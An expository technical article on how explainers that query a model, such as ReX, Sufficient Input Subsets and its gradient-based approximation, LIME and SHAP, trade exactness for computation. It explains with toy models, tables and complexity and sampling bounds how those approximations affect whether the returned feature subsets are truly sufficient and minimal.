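# Approximations inside explainers that query a model, and their effect on faithfulness

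## Explainers that query a model, and why they approximate

An explainer is a method that gives reasons for a machine-learning model's output on one particular input, for instance the words that led a classifier to mark a film review as negative. Many explainers run the model repeatedly on altered copies of the input and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that work by removing features from the input, including LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used. An exact version of such a method usually needs too many runs to be practical, so researchers replace parts of the procedure with estimates. These estimates reduce the computation needed but sometimes change the explanation.

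### A photograph of a peacock

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used a tool called ReX to find which pixels of an image are enough for a classifier to give its label, and did this for 15 classifiers. Given a photograph labeled "peacock", ReX divides it into four regions, covers every combination of regions with a fixed value, and runs the classifier on each result. If the classifier still outputs "peacock", ReX splits the uncovered regions further and repeats the test. ReX repeats the whole process from a new random division, 20 times by default, to produce a map that scores each pixel by its estimated influence on the label. It then starts from a fully covered image and uncovers pixels in order of score until the classifier outputs "peacock" again.

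Each run of the classifier on one image, original or altered, is a model call. Masking means replacing the features outside a chosen subset with other values; here the features are pixels and the replacement value is zero. The pixels that ReX ends up with form a sufficient subset, a set of features that preserves the model's output when the rest are masked. A sufficient subset is minimal if dropping any one feature would make it insufficient. Being minimal is a weaker property than being the smallest, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes the two because an input can have minimal subsets of different sizes.

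ReX's pixel subsets are only approximately minimal because computing exact pixel scores is infeasible. They still reproduce the label, because the last step queries the model itself. Their average size ranged from about 5% of the image for one classifier to 25% for another. For a photograph of a seashell, two classifiers' subsets shared no pixels, so a sufficient subset depends on the classifier as well as the image.

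To test whether a subset of the input is "enough for the label", an explainer must decide how much the output may change and what values replace the rest of the input. ReX accepts a subset if the top label stays the same, even if the classifier's confidence has fallen sharply. Sufficient Input Subsets, the method in *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), instead requires the label's score to stay above a threshold. The methods that Covert and colleagues catalogued replace inputs with zeros, default values, blurred versions, random draws or new content from a generative model.

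None of these replacements is neutral. ReX sets masked pixels to zero after preprocessing, so they may not look black, and almost every masked image is unlike the classifiers' training data. Carter and colleagues replaced each masked feature with its average value. Random draws would have taken more computation and given different answers on different runs, and zeros shifted the predictions more than averages did.

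### Three kinds of sufficiency

Let $x$ be the input, $S$ the features the explainer keeps, $\bar S$ the other features, and $f$ the model's label. The mixed input $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ has the original values on $S$ and replacement values $z$ on $\bar S$. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing methods by the replacement values for which the label must stay the same.

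Baseline sufficiency requires the label to hold for one fixed $z$, such as all zeros:

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

Probabilistic sufficiency requires it to hold with probability at least $\delta$ when the other values come at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (some papers write the threshold as $1-\delta$):

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right] \ge \delta$$

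Robust sufficiency requires it to hold for every $z$ in a stated range $B$, for example all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

$$\forall z \in B:\; f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

A made-up classifier shows how these can differ. It approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and either a guarantor or no debt. Each feature is 1 (present) or 0 (absent). One applicant has a steady income, a guarantor and debt, so the classifier approves the loan. The baseline is all zeros, random values are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the range for robust sufficiency covers every combination of feature values.

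| Features kept | Output with all others at 0 | Share of combinations approved | Approved for every combination? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| income | approved | 3 of 4 | no |
| income, debt | rejected | 1 of 2 | no |
| income, guarantor | approved | 2 of 2 | yes |

Income alone is baseline sufficient. It is probabilistically sufficient at $\delta = 0.7$ but not at $\delta = 0.9$. It is not robustly sufficient, because the model rejects an applicant with a debt and no guarantor. If that combination were the baseline, income alone would not be baseline sufficient either.

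Keeping the debt as well as the income lowers the share of approvals from three quarters to a half, and baseline sufficiency is lost. Bassan and colleagues stress in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the pass rate for a single input can drop in this way when a subset grows. Robust sufficiency does not have this problem, because keeping another feature only narrows the set of cases to cover. *MiSS* (2026) describes an explainer for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds that tests subsets under random perturbations. It assumes that a sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added, which is false in the three-feature loan example.

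Robust sufficiency is the strictest of the three rules when the range covers all possible values, but it can be the easiest to pass when the range is narrow. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan et al.) scored the same subsets under all three rules on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Of the subsets from Sufficient Input Subsets, 98% passed the robust test, 91% the probabilistic one and 46% the baseline one. For Anchors, an explainer that relies on sampling, the figures were 98%, 91% and 16%. The robust test let each pixel outside the subset move by at most 0.12, while the baseline test set all of those pixels to zero. The robust pass rates may also be too high, because they come from an attack that searches for a counterexample and can miss one that exists.

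### Faithful to the model, or convincing to people

Faithfulness is how well an explanation agrees with what the model does, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, even though they have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

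An explanation can also be accurate but implausible. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient subsets in small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The networks they tested, which were ordinary for the time, kept at least 99% confidence on subsets that averaged under 5% of the image, though the remaining pixels looked like nonsense to people. These subsets accurately describe what the networks do with masked images, and they expose a fault that a more plausible explanation would have hidden.

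Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls the validation of these proxies an open problem. Two proxies are common for explanations that highlight parts of an input. The sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted features and checks whether the prediction holds, while the comprehensiveness test removes them and checks whether the model's confidence falls. The two tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation. In their work on Sufficient Input Subsets, Carter and colleagues show a beer review with three separate groups of words, each enough for a positive prediction about the aroma. The prediction stays positive when the first group is masked, so that group does poorly on comprehensiveness even though it does perfectly on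 sufficiency, and both results are correct.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) warns that the baseline used for masking significantly affects faithfulness scores. An explainer that masks with zeros and accepts only subsets that keep the label will score perfectly on a test that also masks with zeros, regardless of how those subsets would perform under blurring or random values. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the replacement rule is reported with it. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. The MNIST percentages do this by measuring the share of test images whose subset stays sufficient under a given replacement rule.

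### What an exact answer costs

An input with $n$ features has $2^n$ subsets. The loan application has 8 subsets, and a table with 13 columns has 8,192. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, counting each pixel as one feature, has about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. Methods that score features face the same growth. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the subsets it could join, and computing them exactly for $n$ features takes $2^n$ model evaluations (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient XAI Techniques*). Even the usual estimate took around 27 seconds for one such photograph.

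Finding a minimal subset takes less computation than finding the smallest one. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for robust sufficiency that starts with all the features, tries dropping each in turn, and puts a feature back only if the rest are no longer sufficient without it. This takes one test per feature, or 1,024 for the small photograph. The resulting minimal subset depends on the order in which the features are tried.

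Testing baseline sufficiency takes one model call, but testing probabilistic sufficiency exactly requires going through every combination of replacement values and its probability. Estimating it from a sample of 1,000 calls leaves a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell whether the true pass rate meets the threshold when the two are close.

In general, no finite number of calls can establish robust sufficiency over a continuous range, because there is always another value to try. The alternative is a verifier, a program that analyzes the network's weights. Bassan and colleagues, in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate it with a toy network that has three inputs. They fix two inputs at 1 and let the third take any value from 0 to 1. Arithmetic on ranges then shows that one hidden unit must lie between 3 and 5. The same arithmetic at the output puts the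 winning class's score between 46 and 55 and its rival's between 15 and 22. These two ranges do not overlap, so the label stays the same for every value of the third input.

The problem is harder for large networks. It is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid progress in practical verifiers, but *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

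Querying a commercial language model also costs money. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a typical LIME explanation takes about 1,000 model calls. Explaining 50 examples with OpenAI's GPT-4o would then take 50,000 calls and cost more than $100. LIME is already an approximation, so an exact explanation would cost even more.

### Where approximations enter

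An explainer of this kind tries subsets in some order, tests each one, and sends its calls to some model. An approximation can enter at any of these steps, or replace the explainer as a whole:

- The order in which the explainer tries subsets can come from a cheap estimate, as in *MiSS*, where a simple stand-in model proposes candidates and calls to the real classifier test them.
- The test of each subset can rest on a sample of replacement values instead of all of them, as it does in Anchors.
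- The model that receives the calls can be a cheaper one, as when Liu and colleagues explain GPT-4o by running small open models in its place.
- A trained predictor can replace the explainer itself and output feature scores in a single pass, although Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, warn that such predictors can produce misleading explanations.

One of these approximations can also be built on another. A predictor learns from examples of correct explanations, but computing exact examples takes too much computation, so *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains predictors on estimates. Random noise in those estimates mostly slowed training, but systematic error led the predictor to learn the wrong function.

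## How an approximation changes which subsets count as sufficient

Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) has an exact and an approximate version, so the effect of the approximation is easy to isolate. The exact version, which Carter and colleagues published in 2018, runs the model on a very large number of masked inputs. Batched Gradient SIS, from 2020, estimates most of those results from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Both versions run the model to confirm that the subsets they return are sufficient.

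### How exact SIS works

SIS needs a model output $f$, usually the confidence in the predicted class, and a threshold $\tau$ that the original input reaches. Let $f(S)$ be the output when the explainer masks every feature outside $S$ with a fixed value, so that $S$ is sufficient if $f(S) \ge \tau$. The method consists of three procedures:

1. BackSelect starts with all the features. It tries masking each one, runs the model on each result, and permanently masks the feature whose loss lowers the output least. It repeats this on the features that remain until none are left, and records the order.
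2. FindSIS starts from the fully masked input and restores features in reverse order, so the last survivor comes back first. It stops as soon as the output reaches $\tau$, and the restored features form the subset.
3. SIScollection sets that subset aside and runs BackSelect and FindSIS again on the other features. It stops when the features that remain cannot reach $\tau$ even together.

Working backward from the full input helps when features matter only in combination. If a model needs two words together, adding either one alone to an empty input doesn't raise the output, so a search that adds features one at a time has no basis for picking them. When BackSelect tries removing either word from the full input, the output falls.

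BackSelect keeps masking after the output drops below the threshold, because the output can recover. Suppose a made-up sentiment model gives the review "fun, not bad" a score of 0.95, and the threshold is 0.9. The words "fun not" score 0.5, "fun bad" 0.4 and "not bad" 0.3, but "fun" alone scores 0.92. BackSelect masks "bad" first, and the score falls to 0.5. If it stopped there, SIS would return all three words. Instead, it masks "not" next, the score rises to 0.92, and FindSIS later returns "fun" alone. Carter and colleagues show a real example with a handwritten 9, where stopping at the first drop below the threshold would have produced a much larger subset with almost the same confidence (0.700 against 0.704).

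Every subset that exact SIS returns is minimal because of how the search works. When only the features in that subset remain, BackSelect tests removing each one and keeps the removal that leaves the highest score. FindSIS tests the resulting smaller subset as it adds features back, and that subset scores below $\tau$. Every other single removal scores no higher, so all of them score below $\tau$ too.

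This does not rule out a much smaller sufficient subset inside the returned one. The stricter definition in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* requires that no proper subset be sufficient. The two definitions agree under robust sufficiency, because adding features to a sufficient subset always leaves it sufficient. They can differ with a fixed mask value. If "not bad" scored 0.6 instead of 0.3, BackSelect would mask "fun" first and SIS would return all three words. Removing any one of them would make the subset insufficient, even though "fun" alone would be sufficient.

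Exact SIS can also miss minimal subsets, because the ones it returns never overlap. A model that needs any two of three features has three minimal subsets, but once SIS sets one pair aside, the remaining feature is not sufficient alone and the search ends. Carter and colleagues wanted disjoint subsets to keep the computation manageable and the list short enough to read. They prove that the list is still complete in another sense, because masking every subset on it brings the output below $\tau$, provided the subsets do not cover the whole input. SIS returns nothing when the fully masked input already reaches $\tau$, since the model would then give the same answer by default.

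### One gradient in place of thousands of calls

For an input with $p$ features, BackSelect makes $p$ calls to choose the first feature to mask, $p-1$ to choose the next, and so on, or $p(p+1)/2$ in total. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels needs 524,800 calls, which took Carter and colleagues 30 to 60 seconds. Their ImageNet photographs have 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 features, so finding one subset for one photograph would take about 4 billion calls. At the speed they reached on the small images, this would take roughly three to five days, and the ImageNet network is far larger. Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of calls.

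Carter and colleagues introduced Batched Gradient SIS in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* to make SIS feasible on such images. It makes fewer calls to the model because it ranks all the pixels at once and masks many of them before ranking again.

The ranking works as follows. Give each pixel a masking variable $m_i$ that runs from 0 (untouched) to 1 (fully masked). The networks use normalized images in which the average value is zero, so masking turns the pixel value $x_i$ into $x_i(1-m_i)$. For an unmasked pixel, the derivative of the output with respect to masking is then

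$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_i} = -x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a color pixel, the right-hand side adds up the three color channels. The derivative gives the effect of masking the pixel very slightly. The method treats it as a guide to the effect of masking the pixel completely:

$$f(\text{pixel } i \text{ masked}) \approx f(\text{now}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_i}$$

A single backward pass gives this derivative for every pixel. The explainer masks the pixels with the highest derivatives first, because masking them is estimated to raise the network's confidence or lower it least.

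Batched Gradient SIS masks the top $k$ pixels together, computes a new gradient on the partly masked image, and repeats until it has masked every pixel. Carter and colleagues used $k=100$, which takes 895 gradient evaluations for a photograph, 894 for full blocks and one for the last pixel. A gradient evaluation takes more computation than a model call because it runs the network forward and then backward, but the method still reduces computation more than a millionfold. It found one subset for each of 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

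FindSIS then works as before, except that it restores whole blocks. It still runs the real model after each block and stops only when the output reaches $\tau$. The subset is therefore always sufficient, however bad the ranking, because in the worst case FindSIS restores the whole image, which reaches $\tau$ by assumption.

The guarantee doesn't cover size, and Carter and colleagues state that the subsets may be larger than those from exact SIS. The proof of minimality no longer applies, since it requires BackSelect to test every single deletion with a real model call. Restoring pixels in blocks of 100 adds at most 99 unnecessary ones by itself, which is few compared with the average subset of some 8,200 pixels, or about 9% of a photograph. Restoring them in the wrong order can add more.

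### How two small subsets become one large one

Consider a made-up model with three features, A, B and C. The variables $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 if the explainer keeps the feature and 0 if it masks it:

$$f = 0.9(a + b - ab) + 0.1c, \qquad \tau = 0.9$$

Either A or B is enough to reach the threshold, and C adds a little. With everything kept, the output is 1.0.

Exact SIS first tries each deletion. Masking A or B leaves the output at 1.0, while masking C lowers it to 0.9. A and B tie. In seqgra, a Python package that includes an implementation of SIS, the earlier feature goes first, so BackSelect masks A. Now B has become essential: masking it would leave 0.1, while masking C leaves 0.9. BackSelect masks C and then B. FindSIS restores B, reaches 0.9 and returns {B}. The other features, A and C, still score 1.0 together, so SIS runs again and returns {A}. C alone scores 0.1, and the search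 ends with two subsets of one feature each. (Read literally, the published pseudocode leaves out the last subset found, but the accompanying text and the seqgra documentation include it.)

The gradient version starts from these derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_A} = -0.9(1-b), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_B} = -0.9(1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_C} = -0.1$$

On the full input, the values for A, B and C are 0, 0 and −0.1. Each value is correct for its own feature, since masking either A or B alone leaves the output unchanged. But with $k=2$, the method masks A and B together, and the output falls from 1.0 to 0.1. C, the least useful feature, is masked last. FindSIS therefore restores C first, which gives an output of 0.1, and then restores A and B together, which raises the output to 1.0. It returns {A, B, C}, and the search ends because no features remain.

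The result is sufficient but three times as large as necessary, and the method has missed both {A} and {B}. Carter and colleagues prove that exact SIS returns each group as its own subset when a model takes the highest score from several separate groups of features, any one of which is enough. When the model takes the lowest score, and so needs every group, exact SIS returns one subset containing them all. A reader who saw only {A, B, C} would therefore naturally but wrongly assume that the model needs all three features.

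Photographs probably contain many such pairs, because neighboring pixels often carry nearly the same information. Either pixel seems unnecessary while the other remains, and a block of 100 pixels can include both.

Setting $k=1$ solves the problem for this model. After masking A, the method computes a new gradient, and the derivative is now −0.9 for B and still −0.1 for C. It masks C next and ends up with {B} and {A}, as exact SIS does. This works because the output is linear in each individual feature, so the derivative equals the true effect of masking one feature.

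Masking one feature at a time is not enough when the output curves. Take a model with two features and the same threshold of 0.9:

$$f = 0.9(2a - a^2) + 0.1b, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_A} = -1.8(1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_B} = -0.1$$

A alone gives 0.9, so {A} is sufficient, and exact SIS finds it. But the derivative for A is zero at $a=1$, so the gradient version ranks A below B and masks A first. FindSIS then restores B, which gives 0.1, and A, which brings the output to 1.0, so it returns {A, B}. The gradient estimate fails because a tiny reduction in A barely changes the output, while removing A entirely lowers it by 0.9.

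Networks can flatten in this way when their internal units saturate, meaning that a stronger input barely changes a unit's output. This can shrink the derivatives for some features more than others, which can change the order of the features. Saturation only at the final output of a two-class model would not change the order, because it shrinks every derivative by the same factor. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10 with $k=1$, it still chose pixels in different parts of the images than exact SIS did.

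### What a cheaper ranking costs on real text

In the 2018 paper, Carter and colleagues compared rankings while keeping FindSIS the same. They looked for words in beer reviews that were sufficient for a neural network's prediction of the aroma rating. Besides the full backward search, they tried three rankings, each computed once per review. The first came from masking each word separately, and the second from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered inputs. The third came from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one.

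| Ranking used | Median share of words kept | Largest share kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real calls, repeated after every removal (exact SIS) | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Real calls, one per word | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

All of these subsets met the threshold, because FindSIS checked each one against the network. The rankings that took less computation produced longer subsets. Ranking words by masking them one at a time raised the median length by about a third, and ranking them by integrated gradients nearly doubled it. In the worst case, the subset from integrated gradients contained almost the entire review.

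In the three-feature model, a ranking that is never updated leads FindSIS to return a subset with an unnecessary feature. Masking A, B and C separately lowers the model's output by 0, 0 and 0.1, so C ranks highest. FindSIS restores C and then B, and returns {B, C}, which would be sufficient without C. Batched Gradient SIS updates its ranking after each block, so the results on the beer reviews are only indirect evidence of how it performs.

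A gradient may also be a poor use of computation if the model runs quickly. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared ways of searching for words that keep a text classifier confident, giving each the same compute budget. They included a gradient-based search, but only their parallel local search, which improves several candidate subsets side by side, consistently beat testing random subsets across six datasets. Their gradient-based search differs from Batched Gradient SIS, and they tested short texts on language models of that period. In a photograph with 89,401 pixels, a random search has little chance of finding a small sufficient subset. Still, the result is a reason to compare any ranking method with random trials that use the same amount of compute.

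### Checking after every removal

A ranking that takes little compute need not produce oversized subsets if the explainer checks each removal. Explainers for robust sufficiency often work this way. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes one that ranks features by letting each vary within a small range while the others stay fixed. For each feature, it computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. A high bound means the score stays high when only that feature varies, so the explainer tries to remove that feature early. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* uses a similar procedure as a baseline. It orders features from least to most locally sensitive, and a verifier tests sufficiency after each tentative removal.

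Such rankings have the same limitation as the gradient, because they also consider one feature at a time. In the three-feature model they would also put A and B first, but with the check, a bad ranking can no longer force the explainer to keep both. Removing A leaves an output of 1.0, so the explainer drops A. Removing B as well would leave 0.1, so it keeps B. Removing C instead leaves 0.9, so it drops C, and the result is {B}.

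For an ImageNet photograph, this would take 89,401 checks, about a hundred times the number of gradient evaluations in Batched Gradient SIS. It would take fewer checks to run Batched Gradient SIS first and then try removing each pixel of the subset it returns, which would add roughly 8,200 calls for an average subset. The published algorithm does not include this removal step. One pass might not be enough, because with a fixed mask value, a pixel that was necessary at first can become removable after others are removed.

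In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) apply the same idea to language models' written reasoning. Their features are reasoning steps, and a subset of steps is sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it sees only those steps. The main method repeatedly deletes the step whose removal seems to do the least harm, and stops when deleting any one of the remaining steps would change the answer. A trace with 10 steps has 1,024 subsets, but this search needs at most 55 checks. For GPT-5 on school mathematics problems, it reduced traces from 9.8 steps to 3.8 on average.

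Unlike exact SIS, this search stops when removing any single step would leave an insufficient subset. Given the review "fun, not bad", it would return all three words, because reaching "fun" would require passing through an insufficient subset. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge that there may be a smaller sufficient subset that can be reached only by changing several steps at once. They also offer a variant that takes less compute, which scores every step once and removes the low scorers first. They warn that two interchangeable steps can both receive low scores even if the answer depends on having one of them, as is the case with A and B.

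On average across six benchmarks, the search removed 46% of the steps, and the remaining steps preserved the original answer in 86% of cases. The search permits a deletion only when the answer survives, so it should preserve the answer every time, as one of the paper's theorems implies. The check during the search must have differed somehow from the final measurement. Randomness in the model's answers could explain the difference, since a subset might pass once and fail when the model runs again.

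### When the check is an estimate too

So far the final decision has rested on real model calls. Suppose the explainer saves those as well and uses the gradient to decide whether a subset is sufficient. For the three-feature model, the linear estimate from the full input is

$$\hat f = 1.0 - 0\cdot(1-a) - 0\cdot(1-b) - 0.1(1-c) = 0.9 + 0.1c$$

This estimate never falls below 0.9, so it accepts all eight subsets, but only six are sufficient. The other two are {C}, whose real output is 0.1, and the empty set, whose real output is 0. FindSIS starts with the empty set, so it would stop there and return the explanation that the model needs none of the three features, although it needs A or B.

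The table compares this check with two other estimates for the same model. In each column, a subset passes if its value is at least 0.9.

| Features kept | Real output | Linear estimate | Sum of integrated gradients | Lower estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
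| A, C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| B, C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| A, B, C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Subsets accepted | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

An approximate search with an exact check can miss smaller sufficient subsets and return ones that are larger than necessary, but every subset it returns reaches the threshold. With an approximate check, the explainer can also present an insufficient subset as sufficient. This distinction matters for components inside language models as well as for pixels and words, since researchers score those components with the same kind of linear estimate.

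Integrated gradients produces different errors. Along the line from the fully masked input to the full one, A and B share the credit for the output that either could produce alone, so each gets 0.45. The check adds up these scores and rejects {A}, {B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, all of which are sufficient. It accepts no insufficient subsets here, but it does for a model that needs two features together. If $f = ab$ and the threshold is 0.5, each feature gets a score of 0.5, and the check accepts {A} even though the model's real output on {A} is 0.

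Carter and colleagues tried such a check on networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Their "Top IG" method adds the highest-scoring positions until their scores sum to the amount needed to reach the threshold, without running the network on them. When the network was run on the selected positions, its output often fell short of the threshold. When they instead used the same scores to rank positions and FindSIS to check the subsets, every subset reached the threshold, but the subsets were significantly longer than those from exact SIS.

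An approximate check can avoid false acceptances by never overestimating the real output. The last column of the table uses $0.9a + 0.1c$, which ignores the output B can produce alone. This estimate is never higher than the real output, so if it reaches 0.9, the real output does too. The check accepts four subsets, all of them sufficient, and wrongly rejects {B} and {B, C}.

Bassan and colleagues use a check of this kind for robust sufficiency in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. They test subsets on a simplified network, built so that any subset sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If a subset fails on the simplified network, the method looks for a counterexample on the original network and rejects the subset if it finds one. Otherwise, it makes the simplified network more detailed and tests again, returning to the original network if necessary. The method therefore finds the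 same minimal subset as a search that uses only the original network and tries the features in the same order.

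## What can be proved about approximate sufficiency checks

Some approximation is unavoidable, because no known algorithm finds the smallest sufficient subset of every input in reasonable time. Bassan and colleagues prove results of this kind in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* for ReLU networks, a common type whose hidden units keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Other researchers have proved how many model calls a sampled check needs, and have built checks that never accept an insufficient subset.

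### Why finding the smallest subset is hard

In this table, $n$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is any positive number, however small.

| Kind of sufficiency | Checking one subset | Finding a smallest subset | Getting within this factor of the smallest size is still hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | one model call | NP-complete | $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |
| Probabilistic | count the replacements that keep the label | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-hard | $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |
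| Robust | rule out every replacement that changes the label | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ |

NP is the class of problems for which a proposed answer is quick to check. Baseline sufficiency is in NP because one model call shows whether a proposed subset of, say, ten pixels preserves the label. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so they are also NP-hard.

Under robust sufficiency, even checking a proposed subset is hard. Searching through subsets would still be an NP problem if a perfect verifier answered every query instantly, and problems with this structure make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$. NP$^{\text{PP}}$ is similar, but its verifier answers counting questions, such as whether more than half of the replacement values keep the label. Computer scientists widely believe that both classes contain problems much harder than those in NP.

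Accepting a sufficient subset somewhat larger than the smallest doesn't make the search easy in general. The whole input, with all $n$ features, is always sufficient and is at most $n$ times as large as the smallest nonempty sufficient subset. For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than $n$ on every network and input, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. For robust sufficiency, the proven limit is a factor of about $\sqrt n$, or 28 for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

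These are worst-case results. The proofs construct networks that encode hard problems from logic and graph theory, and a network trained on photographs may be far easier to explain. Bassan and colleagues note that the theorems do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods. The theorems also concern finding the smallest subset. Finding a minimal subset under robust sufficiency takes only one test per feature, though each test may be slow.

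Under probabilistic sufficiency, testing single deletions can't show that a sufficient subset contains no smaller sufficient subset, because the pass rate can fall and then recover as features are dropped. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues cite an earlier proof that finding a sufficient subset with none smaller inside it is NP-hard, even for decision trees. They prove that the problem stays hard for neural networks when the replacement values come from a fixed dataset, even though the pass rate of any one subset is then easy to compute.

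The difficulty disappears if the pass rate is averaged over all inputs instead of computed for one. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when a feature is added to the set, so deleting features one at a time works. With a fixed dataset, a fast algorithm can also find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. However, the result is a single set of features for the whole model, so it does not explain any particular prediction.

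### Estimating a pass rate from samples

An explainer that tests probabilistic sufficiency usually estimates the pass rate. It draws $M$ random replacements, runs the model on each, and records the share $\hat p$ that keep the label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far this share is likely to be from the true rate $p$:

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat p - p| > t\,\right] \le 2e^{-2t^2M}$$

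To keep the chance of a larger error below $\gamma$, set the right-hand side to at most $\gamma$ and solve for $M$:

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2t^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, $t$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.05, so $M \ge 3.689/0.005 \approx 737.8$ and the explainer needs 738 calls. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses this bound, which holds for any model and any number of features if the draws are independent and come from the intended distribution.

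Raising the confidence level adds relatively few calls, with 99.9% confidence requiring 1,521. Greater precision adds many more, and an error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445 calls at 95% confidence. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. The error of ordinary random sampling shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 points and 1% requires about 10,000.

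An estimate that is accurate to within 0.05 can still fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the explainer makes 738 calls. A subset with a true rate of 0.94 will score at least 0.95 about 11% of the time. To rule out such errors with this bound, the explainer would have to require a sample rate of 1.00 (0.95 + 0.05). It would then almost always reject a subset with a true rate of 0.97, which should pass.

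An explainer that accepts a subset only when every sampled test passes needs far fewer calls. A subset with a true pass rate below 0.95 passes 59 independent tests in a row less than 5% of the time, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$.

Testing many candidates raises the risk of a false acceptance. If 1,000 subsets all have a true pass rate of 0.90, and an explainer tests each with 100 calls against a threshold of 0.95, about 58 will pass by chance on average. An explainer that returns the first subset to pass would almost certainly return an insufficient one.

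One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the $K$ candidates, using fresh samples for each:

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\gamma)}{2t^2}$$

For 1,000 candidates, this gives 2,120 calls each, or 2.12 million in total. The number of calls per candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates, so the total grows slightly faster than the number of candidates. Picking a candidate from small samples and then running one careful test on fresh samples takes fewer calls. If that test fails and the explainer tries another candidate, the bound has to allow for the extra test.

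Choosing replacement values more carefully can also reduce the number of model calls. Baniecki and colleagues use kernel thinning, which selects a small set of data points distributed much like the full dataset. Across four explanation methods and more than 50 datasets, it often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many calls. They tested feature scores and similar averages, not sufficiency checks. The method could work for sufficiency checks too, since a pass rate is also an average, but the figure of 738 calls would no longer apply because it assumes independent draws.

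### What a high pass rate leaves out

Suppose an explanation leaves 20 yes-or-no features free, and all $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) combinations of their values are equally likely. Even at a 95% pass rate, 52,428 of those combinations can change the label.

Sampling cannot establish that there are no failures. If exactly one combination changes the label, 738 random draws have about a 0.07% chance of including it. A sample with no failures is therefore good evidence of a high pass rate but almost no evidence of robust sufficiency.

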